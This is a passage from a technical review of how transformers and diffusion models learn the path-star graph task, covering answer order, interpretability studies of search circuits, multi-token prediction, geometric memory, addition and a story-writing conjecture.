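The order comes from both the training and the rule for choosing which proposal to keep. Training on random patterns doesn't favour any order, but it makes the model confident about some positions and unsure of others. The rule turns those differences into an order by keeping the most confident proposal.

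*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* shows the effect of the rule by making a diffusion model complete the first five positions of a ten-node path before starting the last five. The model filled in the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards, so it had not learned a fixed order. Another model, trained on graphs with a junction near each end of the path and a named node in the middle, started at the middle node and worked outward in both directions, again taking the steps that have only one possible result.

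The two Scatter runs used the same decoding rule, but one filled in the path from the target and the other from the start, so the difference came from training.

This also weakens Frydenlund's explanation. The newer diffusion models train on random orders too, and many of them still end up working backwards, so treating all orders alike isn't enough to prevent it. Short arms aren't the obstacle either, since Wang and colleagues' successful run used the reverse order on five nodes.

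The amount of data doesn't account for the difference either. Frydenlund's encoder-only models trained on two million graphs, more than twice as many as Wang and colleagues used, but rarely succeeded on five arms of five nodes without structured samples. The newer models have more layers than Frydenlund's smaller ones and encode token positions differently, and the 50-million-graph experiments also train on the prompt. No experiment separates the effects of these factors. A direct test would compare one trained model's accuracy when it fills in the answer from left to right, in random order, and in order of confidence.

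Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning for Insertion-based Generation*, have the model learn the order in which to build an answer. They object that ordinary training on random orders covers every possible order, 24 for a four-node answer and about 3.6 million for a ten-node one, although few of them suit the problem. In their model, one network reads the complete training answer and proposes an order for building it. Another learns to choose where to insert the next node and what to insert. Training adjusts both networks to favour orders that make the answer easier to predict. The researchers report that this improves results on planning tasks.

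## What do models that succeed compute inside?

A diffusion model fills in its answer step by step, so researchers can see which end it starts from. A left-to-right model that writes the correct leading node has already done the search inside its layers. To find out how, researchers have to examine its attention and internal vectors.

The path-star task suits this kind of study because researchers know its best algorithm. There are only a few ways to compute the leading node, and each predicts different attention. Take the running example at the moment when the model has to write the 8:

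| Mechanism | Attention it predicts | Leading node |
|---|---|---|
| Edge lookup from the start node | To "4 9", "4 8" and "4 5" equally, whatever the target is | Right one time in three |
| Step-by-step backward walk | To "2 7" in one layer and to "8 2" in a later one | Right |
| Doubling | Between edges all over the list at once, linking longer stretches in each layer | Right |
| Lookup by position | To a token at a fixed distance, whatever its label is | Right only if the prompt keeps each arm's edges together |

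On short arms, the backward walk and doubling need about the same number of layers, so the main difference between them is whether the computation happens at one position or at many.

An attention pattern alone is weak evidence. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason in writing, points out that strong attention to a token doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it. Three other methods go further:

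- **Linear probes** are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from an internal vector, such as which node comes before the 7. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the fact, but the model may not use it.
- **Activation patching** copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the output changes, the model was using something in that vector.
- **Causal scrubbing** tests a specific claim about what a component does. Suppose the claim is that an attention head only passes on "the node before the target is 2". Replacing its output with its output on another graph where that is also true should then do no harm.

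The score for causal scrubbing is

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where the three losses are those of the altered model, of uniform guessing and of the original model. A score of 1 means that the model works as well as before.

### A two-layer circuit that starts at the target

Huang and colleagues explain in detail how multi-token prediction could produce a backward search on path-star graphs. They study a simplified, attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Each layer appends its result to a token's vector instead of adding it in, so the layers' contributions stay separate.

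Their example has two arms of three nodes, 3 → 7 → 2 and 3 → 6 → 0. The input is

`3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3`

and the answer is "3 6 0". The first eight tokens are the four edges, without separators. The last two are the query, with the target, 0, before the start node, 3. That final 3 also serves as the first token of the answer, so the model has to predict the 6 next.

In layer 1, two positions each attend to the position before them. The last position, which holds the 3, retrieves the target, 0, from the query. The fourth position, which holds the 0 in the edge "6 0", retrieves the 6.

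In layer 2, the last position searches for the 0 it has just retrieved. It finds the fourth position and copies the 6 that layer 1 put there. The 0 in the query would also match, so layer 2 has to learn to ignore that position.

This circuit resembles an induction head with the roles exchanged, since it matches the token at a position and copies the one before it. Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning. They saw the attention pattern in the simplified model when they trained it to predict two tokens ahead. The same model trained by next-token prediction failed and didn't show the pattern.

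### Gradient decoupling

The two output heads in the simplified model depend on different layers. Let Z list the labels of the tokens, one row per position, and let S⁽¹⁾ and S⁽²⁾ be the attention weights of the two layers, with the subscript T picking out the last position. The heads then compute

$$f_1 = S^{(2)}_{T}\, S^{(1)} Z, \qquad f_2 = S^{(1)}_{T}\, Z.$$

The first head predicts the next token and uses both layers. The second predicts the token after that and uses only layer 1. The training loss for the example is

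$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac14 \log f_1(6) - \tfrac14 \log f_1'(0) - \tfrac12 \log f_2(0),$$

where f₁′ is the first head's output after the 6 has replaced the final 3.

The last term trains layer 1 without passing through layer 2, whatever state layer 2 is in. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The term trains layer 1 to find the target from the last position. The target is always one place back, in the query, while any given position in the edge list holds it only one time in eight. So layer 1 learns to attend one place back, which is half of the circuit.

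Next-token prediction lacks this term, so layer 1 learns only through layer 2. An untrained layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. The gradient then pushes layer 1 to attend to positions where the leading node might be, all of which are in the edge list. The second-to-last position never holds the leading node, so the gradient reduces attention to it, even though the circuit needs that attention to increase.

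### What the theorems prove

Huang and colleagues state three theorems about this model:

- **The circuit is a stationary point.** If both layers attend only to the positions described above, the gradient is zero.
- **Multi-token training reaches the circuit.** In the first phase, training adjusts layer 1 on the second head's loss alone. In the second phase, it freezes layer 1 and adjusts layer 2 to predict the 6.
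- **Next-token training starts in the wrong direction.** With all the weights at zero, the expected gradient lowers layer 1's attention to the previous position and raises its attention to earlier ones.

The second theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the weights start at zero and that layer 1 attends by distance alone, ignoring the labels. Ordinary training has no separate phases and updates all the layers at once.

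The theorem also assumes the decoupling, because the second head can read only from layer 1. In the usual form of multi-token prediction, both heads read the output of the whole shared body, so the extra loss passes through every layer. Huang and colleagues imposed the restriction after seeing that a less restricted model had learned weights of roughly this form, which is evidence that decoupling can develop in training, at least in a two-layer model.

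The third theorem covers only the very start of training. Layer 2 also begins to change immediately, and the theorem doesn't cover the effects of that change. The proof therefore doesn't establish the claim that next-token prediction "structurally" prevents the circuit from forming.

The circuit in the first theorem finds the leading node but can't complete the path, because after the 6 it predicts 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the error but argue that its gradient is exponentially small, so training wouldn't correct it. But by their own calculation, the loss from this error grows in proportion to the size of the circuit's weights, which means its gradient doesn't vanish. The zero-gradient result holds for the other two terms of the loss. The circuit is a good account of how a model could choose the leading node, but the full training objective would still push the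 weights away from it.

The example also leaves out the main difficulty of the path-star task, which is chaining several lookups. On an arm of three nodes, a single inward lookup from the target finds the leading node, so the theorems don't show how a model learns to chain lookups.

### The check on a larger model

Huang and colleagues then trained standard transformers with eight layers, eight heads per layer and 25 million parameters on a million graphs with five arms of five nodes. The model trained to predict three tokens ahead got every test answer right. The one trained by next-token prediction answered 97 per cent correctly on the training graphs and 20 per cent on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

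When writing the leading node, the successful model attended mainly to the target, in layers 3 and 4, while the failed model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. This fits the successful model searching backward and the failed model looking up edges from the start.

Huang and colleagues say that the result confirms the reverse-reasoning mechanism, but it is only correlational because they didn't alter the attention to see whether the answer changed. The maps are also averages over 544 graphs and all eight heads. Attention to the target shows up clearly in an average because the query is in the same position in every prompt. The edges of the correct arm change position between prompts, so averaging by position would blur any attention that followed them step by step. The maps are good evidence that the successful model attends to the target, but they don't show how it gets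 from there to the leading node.

### A backward walk in a model trained on trees

The causal evidence for a backward walk is much stronger in a next-token model trained on trees. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer decoder-only model with one attention head per layer. The prompt contained the shuffled edges of a 16-node binary tree, then the target and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the target. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

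Such trees supply the shorter practice problems that a path-star answer lacks.

The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. After this layer, a probe could read the whole edge from its second token with an F1 score of 1.00 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.11 before it. The first layer also copies the target to the position where the model writes its next node.

Each later layer can then look up the next node inward at that position. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the attention heads that do this. A six-layer model can take up to five steps back, one in each later layer.

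The researchers used causal scrubbing to test whether the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the target. They replaced each head's output with the output it produced on another tree that had the same node in that position. The model performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges, which shows that these heads carry the information the backward walk requires.

On longer paths, the model supplements this walk by also walking back from other nodes, using the positions of tokens such as commas as working memory. It then joins these partial paths to the one from the target. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at these positions, predictions didn't change for distances of up to four edges, hardly changed at five, and changed considerably beyond that. The model therefore uses the stored partial paths mostly when the walk from the target doesn't cover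 the whole distance.

The model also has a fallback for long paths, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess on a tree, but it would be useless on a path-star graph, because every leading node has exactly one child unless the arms have only two nodes.

This evidence is limited because Brinkmann and colleagues used separate tokens to mark whether a node was the start or the end of an edge, which makes lookups easier. They also analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they shuffled the edges in the training prompts. They report that other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms, but they didn't study them in detail.

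### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues found something closer to doubling in their six-layer models, which have no causal mask and name the next node on a path through a general graph. At each node's position, the model stores a set of nodes that it has found to be reachable from that node, or able to reach it. In each layer, a position can copy the set stored at a node on the boundary of its own set and merge the two. If node 1's set extends to node 3, and node 3's set extends to node 5, one merge adds node 5 to node 1's set.

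Saparov and colleagues work backwards from the model's output on a single graph. They change each attention weight in the last layer, first to zero and then to a large value, and keep the weights for which this noticeably affects the prediction. They repeat this in the earlier layers. To find what each important weight depends on, they change one node label or remove one position from the input and trace the effect with activation patching. They then link the important attention operations into a chain from the input to the output.

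They count a graph as explained if unbroken chains of merges from the first layer to the output carry every node on the correct path. They applied the method to 2,000 graphs, 100 for each lookahead. It explained almost all of them in the trained models but did not find the algorithm in an untrained model, which served as a control because a flexible enough method could find chains in any network.

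The trained model often merges smaller sets than it could. With ideal doubling, each layer would merge the largest sets available, as in the construction by Ma and Sojoudi. Training didn't penalize the smaller merges, since the model had more layers than its graphs required. Saparov and colleagues use this inefficiency to explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

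The interventions show that individual links in the chain affect the computation, but not that the merges alone are enough to explain it, because the analysis discards operations that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues accept that the model may use other methods alongside merging. Brinkmann and colleagues use causal scrubbing to test more directly whether their own explanation is sufficient, at least on short paths.

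The causal mask may explain why the two mechanisms differ, since it hinders merging inside a shuffled edge list more than it hinders a walk after the list. But the models were also trained on different kinds of graph, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mask.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) also reports merging in models with a causal mask. In one example, the model has to go from 4 to 7 by way of 5, and the trace shows it combining the edges "4 5" and "5 7" to choose the 5. Because the path has only two edges, this merge could be part of a backward walk or the first round of doubling.

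### Next-token models that solve short arms

Neither of the causal studies examines a decoder-only model trained on path-star graphs. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues didn't try that combination. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained such a model, with eight layers and one attention head per layer, to write only the leading node, using next-token prediction.

Xu and colleagues' model learned most graphs with arms of four nodes, but none with arms of five. This is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The shortest arms in the original experiments had five nodes, a length at which Xu and colleagues' model also failed. Their result is evidence against extending Huang and colleagues' third theorem to standard transformers, because it shows that next-token prediction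 can find the leading node on an arm of four nodes, which takes one more lookup than the case in the theorem.

To see how the successful models worked, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the attention to edges went to the correct arm. A model that ignores the target should give it a share of about 1/D. On arms of five nodes, where training failed, the shares were:

| Arms (D) | Share of attention on the correct arm | 1/D |
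|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On arms of four nodes, the share was well above 1/D in the solved cases with three or more arms. In the attention maps, attention also moved backward along the arm from layer to layer. With two arms, the share stayed near one half even when the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model followed one arm outward and chose the other if the first didn't end at the target, but they didn't test this. All this evidence comes from attention, without interventions, so a backward walk is the likely mechanism but not an established one.

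The mistakes of larger models suggest the same thing. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several large language models, including GPT-4o, each on graphs of a single size, and tested them on graphs with longer arms. When these models failed, they usually named a node further along the correct arm. A model that walks back from the target and stops too soon would make this mistake, whereas one that guesses among the neighbours of the start node would usually name a node on the wrong arm.

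### What is known about the reversed order

No published study appears to have used probing or patching to compare next-token models trained on forward and reversed path-star answers. The usual account of the reversed order, that the model does one inward lookup for each token, is therefore inferred from the structure of the task and from what the models get right.

The inference is plausible. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* calls the reversed path "algorithmically trivial". Xu and colleagues found that models allowed to write the backward walk before answering learned arms needing 20 steps of lookahead within 20 training updates. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can write a path from a tree's goal to its root, one step at a time. To write the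 path from root to goal, the paper's construction first finds the backward path and then reverses it.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* comes closest to the missing comparison. It trains models in both orders and examines their internal representations as well as their accuracy. It reports that left-to-right models represent how deep the nodes lie in the graph, while diffusion models rely on matching the identities of neighbouring nodes. Because this finding compares two kinds of model, it doesn't show what changes inside one kind when the answer order changes.

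Accuracy doesn't show how a model finds the reversed answer, because different computations can produce it. In the running example, a model that has written "7 2" could find the 8 by taking one step inward from the 2. It could also start again from the 7 and take two steps, or it could have worked out the whole arm before writing anything.

Replacing the 2 with a 10 would separate the first possibility from the others. A model that looks inward from the last written node would then write 5, while a model that starts again from the target would still write 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran a similar test on the forward order. When they supplied a random neighbour of the start node, their models followed the wrong arm. Finding where a reversed model makes its lookups would also require patching its layers, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for trees.

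## Does answer order matter outside path-star graphs in the prompt?

Answer order also matters in three-digit addition, although the forward order only slows learning there rather than preventing it. A model that has memorised a path-star graph during training, instead of reading a new one in each prompt, can learn to write paths even in forward order. It is still a conjecture that something like the path-star failure happens in ordinary text.

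### A graph stored in the weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which Nagarajan co-wrote, every example comes from one fixed path-star graph, and the prompt contains no edge list. The model has to store the edges in its weights, meaning its trained parameters. If the fixed graph were the running example, there would be two kinds of training text:

- **Edges:** all nine edges as pairs of tokens, in both directions, such as "8 2" and "2 8".
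- **Paths:** the full paths for some of the arms only. The prompt is an end node, such as 3, and the answer is "4 9 1 3".

The test prompt is an end node, such as 7, whose path was not in the training set. The model has seen "4 8", "8 2" and "2 7" separately, but never the path that joins them. It must answer in forward order, writing the 8 before the 2.

The real graphs are far larger than any in the original task:

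| Arms (D) | Nodes per arm (M) | Nodes in the graph | Chance (%) | Inward lookups to the leading node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 20,001 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 50,001 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90,001 | 0.01 | 8 |

The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model of similar size, both from scratch. The training set mixed all the edges with the paths for 75 per cent of the arms. Adding a few pause tokens after each path prompt sped up learning.

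Trained with ordinary next-token prediction, both models wrote unseen paths correctly far more often than chance. Accuracy reached 100 per cent in the best cases, on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. When the graph is in the prompt, the same kind of training fails on graphs of nine nodes.

The original explanation of the failure has two parts, and the researchers tested which one no longer applies. Recalling an edge from the weights may be harder than finding it in the prompt. If so, the model would learn the Clever Hans cheat more slowly and have time to learn the backward walk from the later answer nodes. It should then learn the node next to the target first and the leading node last, as GPT-2 Large did in teacherless training. But neither model learned the nodes in any particular order.

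The other possibility is that the leading node is no longer hard to learn by itself. To test this, the researchers removed the training loss on all later nodes, and the models still learned to predict the leading node on unseen arms. All arms in a graph have the same length, and the training and test arms share only the start node, so the training data contained no shorter problems and no pieces of test paths to copy. When the graph is in the prompt, models trained only on the leading node fail to learn it.

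### How the long chain disappears

According to the paper, the model doesn't need the backward walk because of how it stores the graph. The paper compares two kinds of memory. Both use embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, and f(u)[v] is the score the model gives to v as the next token after u.

In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and a separate matrix W lists the edges:

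$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)\in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top.$$

The score is high only if an edge joins u and v. To get from 7 to 8, a model with this memory has to look up 2 and then 8, the same chain of lookups as before.

In a geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the graph:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

Training moves the embeddings of connected nodes close together, and nodes several edges apart on the same arm end up close as well. Suppose the embeddings of 8, 2 and 7 all lie near (1, 0, 0), those of 9, 1 and 3 near (0, 1, 0), and those of 5, 10 and 6 near (0, 0, 1). The model can then find the leading node for 7 in one step, however long the arm is, by comparing 7's embedding with those of the three neighbours of 4 instead of walking along the arm. The dot product is about 1 for node 8 and about 0 for nodes 9 and 5.

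This can't work in the original task, where the labels are random. Nodes 7 and 8 may share an arm in one prompt and lie on different arms in the next, so no fixed position for their embeddings would help.

The trained models showed this arrangement. Each arm's end node usually matched the leading node on its own arm more closely than any other leading node. The pattern also appeared in models trained only on single edges, with no paths. When such a model was then trained to name leading nodes, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms, although the accuracy often collapsed soon afterwards.

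They also froze the embeddings at arbitrary values, which forces the model to use an associative memory, and the model failed to learn the leading node. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in the embeddings, because it shows the model needs to be able to rearrange its embeddings.

To explain how single edges can teach a model about distant nodes, the paper turns to the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of Aʰ count the walks of h steps between two nodes. If A has eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors eₖ, then

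$$A^h = \sum_k \lambda_k^h\, e_k e_k^\top.$$

Raising A to a power keeps its eigenvectors but increases the relative weight of those with large eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 2 counts twice as much as an eigenvalue of 1 in A, and 32 times as much in A⁵. A model that stores mainly the top eigenvectors of A therefore stores an approximate map of which nodes are several steps apart. The researchers show that a very simple two-layer model tends to do this, even when it has room to store everything.

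The researchers don't know why larger models develop geometric memory rather than associative memory. On a tiny path-star graph, a network with frozen embeddings learned the associative version in two training steps, while the geometric version took about 100 steps to form. The geometric version doesn't take up less space either, but models still ended up with it in most of the experiments.

### Edge direction and answer order

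Forward and reverse answers still differ when the graph is in the weights, but much less. The models generally learned reverse paths faster and more accurately than forward ones. What mattered more was the direction in which they had memorised the edges:

| Edges in training | Forward paths | Reverse paths |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions ("2 7" and "7 2") | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Outward only ("2 7") | Poor | Poor |
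| Inward only ("7 2") | Failed | High accuracy, mainly on smaller graphs |

The last row is the easiest to explain. A model that has memorised "7 2", "2 8" and "8 4" can write the reverse path by following one edge after another, without having learned anything about the arm as a whole.

The failure with outward edges is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to recall v from u can't recall u from v. For instance, a model that can name a country's capital may be unable to name the country when given the capital. Edges in the prompt don't cause this problem, because attention can search for a node at either end of an edge.

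It is less clear why forward paths require edges in both directions. The researchers suspect that without the inward edges, the model either arranges the embeddings less well or can't retrieve what they contain. On tiny graphs, the geometric arrangement formed even with edges in only one direction.

Another experiment used a graph that branches after the first step. Each leading node starts a tree in which every node except the leaves has two children. The transformer again did better than chance on unseen paths, but it did much worse when the test paths came from trees with no training paths than when training and test paths shared their early nodes. The near-perfect results on path-star graphs may therefore not carry over to messier graphs.

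### Binary trees in the prompt

Huang and colleagues put the graph in the prompt again, but removed the cheat by replacing the star with a binary tree. Suppose the path runs from 4 through 8 to 2, and 8 has another child, 5. Even when the model is given the correct path up to 8, looking up 8's children gives both 2 and 5, so it has to use the target to choose between them.

They trained a 16-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, then models of different sizes on a million examples, with three runs each. They call the graph a "5-node binary tree", where "5-node" seems to refer to the length of its paths.

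Next-token prediction improved with scale, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, and its advantage was largest when data or model size was limited. This is probably because predicting further ahead provides more training signal from each example. When the model has to predict two nodes ahead, it must make a second decision at each position about which branch leads to the target.

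The experiment didn't include reversed answers. On a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the reverse path would again take one lookup per token. The forward path is harder, but the tree provides enough useful training targets for a model to learn it.

### Countdown and 3-SAT

Huang and colleagues also compared the two objectives on two problems that don't involve finding a path.

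In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 11, 14, 40 and 97 and the target is 19, one solution is (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). Starting with 97 − 40 = 57 makes sense only if the solver has already noticed that the other two numbers can make 3.

In 3-SAT, the model receives a logical formula and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". A small example is

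$$x_1 \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3).$$

The first clause makes x₁ true. The second then makes x₂ true, and the third makes x₃ true.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. One token ahead is ordinary next-token prediction.

| Tokens predicted ahead | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
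| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain is 77 points on 3-SAT but less than 5 on Countdown. Predicting more tokens didn't always help, since accuracy on both tasks dropped when going from three tokens to four. On Countdown, the difference between two and seven tokens is so small that confirming the ranking would take more than the usual three runs.

Something like the Clever Hans cheat may explain the large gain on 3-SAT. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct values of the earlier variables when it predicts a later one. If those values make all but one part of a clause false, the last part has to be true, and the model can fill it in from that clause alone. For the first variable, the model has no earlier values to use. Huang and colleagues' accuracies are for whole tasks, so they can't confirm that next-token prediction fails at the first variable.

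The small formula also shows why reversing the answer isn't a general remedy. Writing x₁ first is easy because one clause determines its value, while writing x₃ first requires the whole chain of reasoning. If the names of x₁ and x₃ were swapped, the easy order would be reversed. The best order in 3-SAT therefore depends on the formula, whereas the same fixed order is easy for every path-star graph. Huang and colleagues changed only the training objective, so their results don't show how much a better order would help.

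### Three-digit addition

Bachmann and Nagarajan compared the two orders directly for addition. They cite Lee and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, who found that models learn addition from far fewer examples when they write the sum backwards.

The reason is the carry. Adding by hand starts with the units, and whenever a column adds up to 10 or more, it passes a 1 to the column on its left. Number the columns from the right, and write xⱼ and yⱼ for the two digits in column j, sⱼ for the digit of the sum, and cⱼ for the carry into the column, with c₁ = 0. Then

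$$s_j = (x_j + y_j + c_j) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{j+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j + y_j + c_j \ge 10,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A change in the last column can change every digit of the answer. With sums padded to four digits, 457 + 542 is 0999, while 457 + 543 is 1000. A model that writes the sum in the usual left-to-right order has to work out the carries from all three columns before it can write the first digit.

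In reverse order, the model writes the units first and needs only one new column for each digit. It can recover the carry, which isn't written in the answer, from the last digit it wrote. A column carries a 1 exactly when its digit in the sum is smaller than xⱼ + yⱼ. In 457 + 543, the units column carries a 1 because its digit in the sum is 0, which is less than 7 + 3, while in 457 + 542 the digit is 9, which equals 7 + 2, so there is no carry.

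Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a GPT-Mini-style transformer to add three-digit numbers, with the digits of the sum in the usual order, in reverse order, or in the usual order with teacherless training. At each step, they drew problems at random from all pairs of three-digit numbers outside a test set, including numbers with leading zeros. The model learned fastest from reversed sums, slightly more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest with ordinary training on sums in the usual order.

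The orders rank the same way here as on path-star graphs, but the effect is milder, probably because the first digit of the sum rarely depends on every column. It depends on whether the hundreds column produces a carry. The two digits in that column determine this on their own unless they add up to exactly 9, which happens in one case out of ten. The tens column determines the carry in nine tenths of the remaining cases, so the model needs the units in only 1 per cent of problems. On a path-star graph, every example requires the full walk to the leading node.

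The later digits are even easier to predict, because the units digit needs no carry and the tens digit needs at most one. A forward sum therefore contains shorter versions of its hardest prediction. Frydenlund added similar shorter versions to the path-star task by varying the targets and the arm lengths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take the faster learning with teacherless training as a hint that ordinary training also leads to some form of cheating here, though they find it harder to identify. Their example is adding two single digits. If the model is given a tens digit of 1, the units digit is more likely to be small. Of the 45 pairs of digits that add up to 10 or more, nine give a units digit of 0 and none give a 9. This clue helps the model predict the next token but, unlike an edge lookup, rarely determines it.

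In sums with long carries, though, the digits already revealed can determine the next one. Take 457 + 543 after the model has seen the correct first two digits of the answer, 1 and 0. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so the tens column must have produced a carry. The tens digits also add up to 9, so the units column must have produced a carry too, and the tens digit of the answer is 0. The model can work this out without looking at the units digits. So teacher forcing can remove the need to follow a carry in the rare examples that would best teach the model to do it. Whether GPT-Mini learns this trick is untested.

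### The story-writing conjecture

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main example outside mathematics is a story with a twist. Two friends, Alex and Bob, want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex but fails to stop him, and Alex defeats Bob. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent under orders to attack Alex. He failed on purpose to keep the king's trust without harming his friend, and he now passes on secrets that help Alex win.

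Since the author must plan the explanation first, the betrayal resembles the leading node, and the explanation resembles the nodes closer to the target.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training would fail in two stages. The model would first learn to predict the resolution from the preceding events, which takes only simple deduction. Predicting the resolution would then provide little training signal for how to set up the betrayal, so the model would learn to treat betrayals as arbitrary events. When writing its own stories, it would introduce twists at random and then invent forced explanations for them.

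They limit the conjecture to models trained only on raw, unannotated stories and say it is not straightforward to test. They also say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

The analogy is weak in two places. On a path-star graph, the cheat brings the loss on the rest of the arm almost to zero. In a story, a betrayal can have many explanations, and even a reader who guesses the right one can't predict the words that describe it, so the later text would keep providing a training signal. Stories also vary in how far the explanation is from the twist. Some reveal a motive in the next sentence, which could teach a model the short version of the problem before the long one.

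These two differences make a complete failure like the one on path-star graphs less likely, but neither guarantees that a model learns to plan. The signal that remains after the easy deductions may be about style or word choice rather than how events depend on each other.

### Branching text and capable chatbots

Nagarajan concedes much of this in the *FAQ*, where he writes that the striking failure depends on paths that don't branch, and that language is not like this. His view is closer to Frydenlund's than the 2024 paper might suggest. Frydenlund doubts that the failure carries over to tasks without shuffled graphs.

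He gives two reasons for still taking the problem seriously. The first is that developers also use next-token prediction on other kinds of data, such as protein sequences and records of human behaviour, and he points to a paper in which models that imitate people learn shortcuts. The second is wasted supervision, and he cites the addition experiment as an example. The binary trees also support this argument, because models trained with next-token prediction learned them, but usually less well than models trained with multi-token prediction on the same examples.

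Another common objection is that current chatbots solve the path-star puzzle easily. Nagarajan replies that his question is about skills that models still lack. A chatbot may also write out its reasoning before it answers, which lets it first trace the path backward from the goal. If so, its success is only weak evidence that next-token training on answers without reasoning would have taught it to solve the puzzle.

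Nagarajan agrees that written reasoning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, could teach a model what next-token training has failed to teach it. But he thinks creative work may be hard to reward because good results are rare, and that some problems may depend on a "spark" that nobody can write out as steps. He also asks whether reinforcement learning can teach skills that the model doesn't already have in some form.

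Evidence from full-scale language models is indirect. According to Huang and colleagues, multi-token prediction substantially improves scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 use it. This fits the idea that next-token prediction fails to teach models something about real text. But benchmark scores don't show which tokens became easier to predict, so the improvement may not come from better planning.

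Questions that combine two stored facts provide a different kind of evidence. To answer "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?", a model must recall the birthplace and then its calling code. If pretrained models stored facts as geometrically as the models trained on large path-star graphs, they might answer such questions without writing down the intermediate step. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes the published results as limited or mixed. It suggests that the reversal curse or a lack of extra tokens for computation may partly explain them, but leaves the question open.

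The reversal curse is the clearest sign that the order of training text affects what language models can do, and adding reversed or reordered copies of the text is one of the known remedies. But the curse concerns which questions a model can answer about a stored fact, not whether it can plan an answer before writing it. To test the story-writing conjecture, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on the same stories, one with a short plot outline before each story and the other with the outline after it. They could then have both models write stories and compare how well the plot twists fit the explanations that follow.
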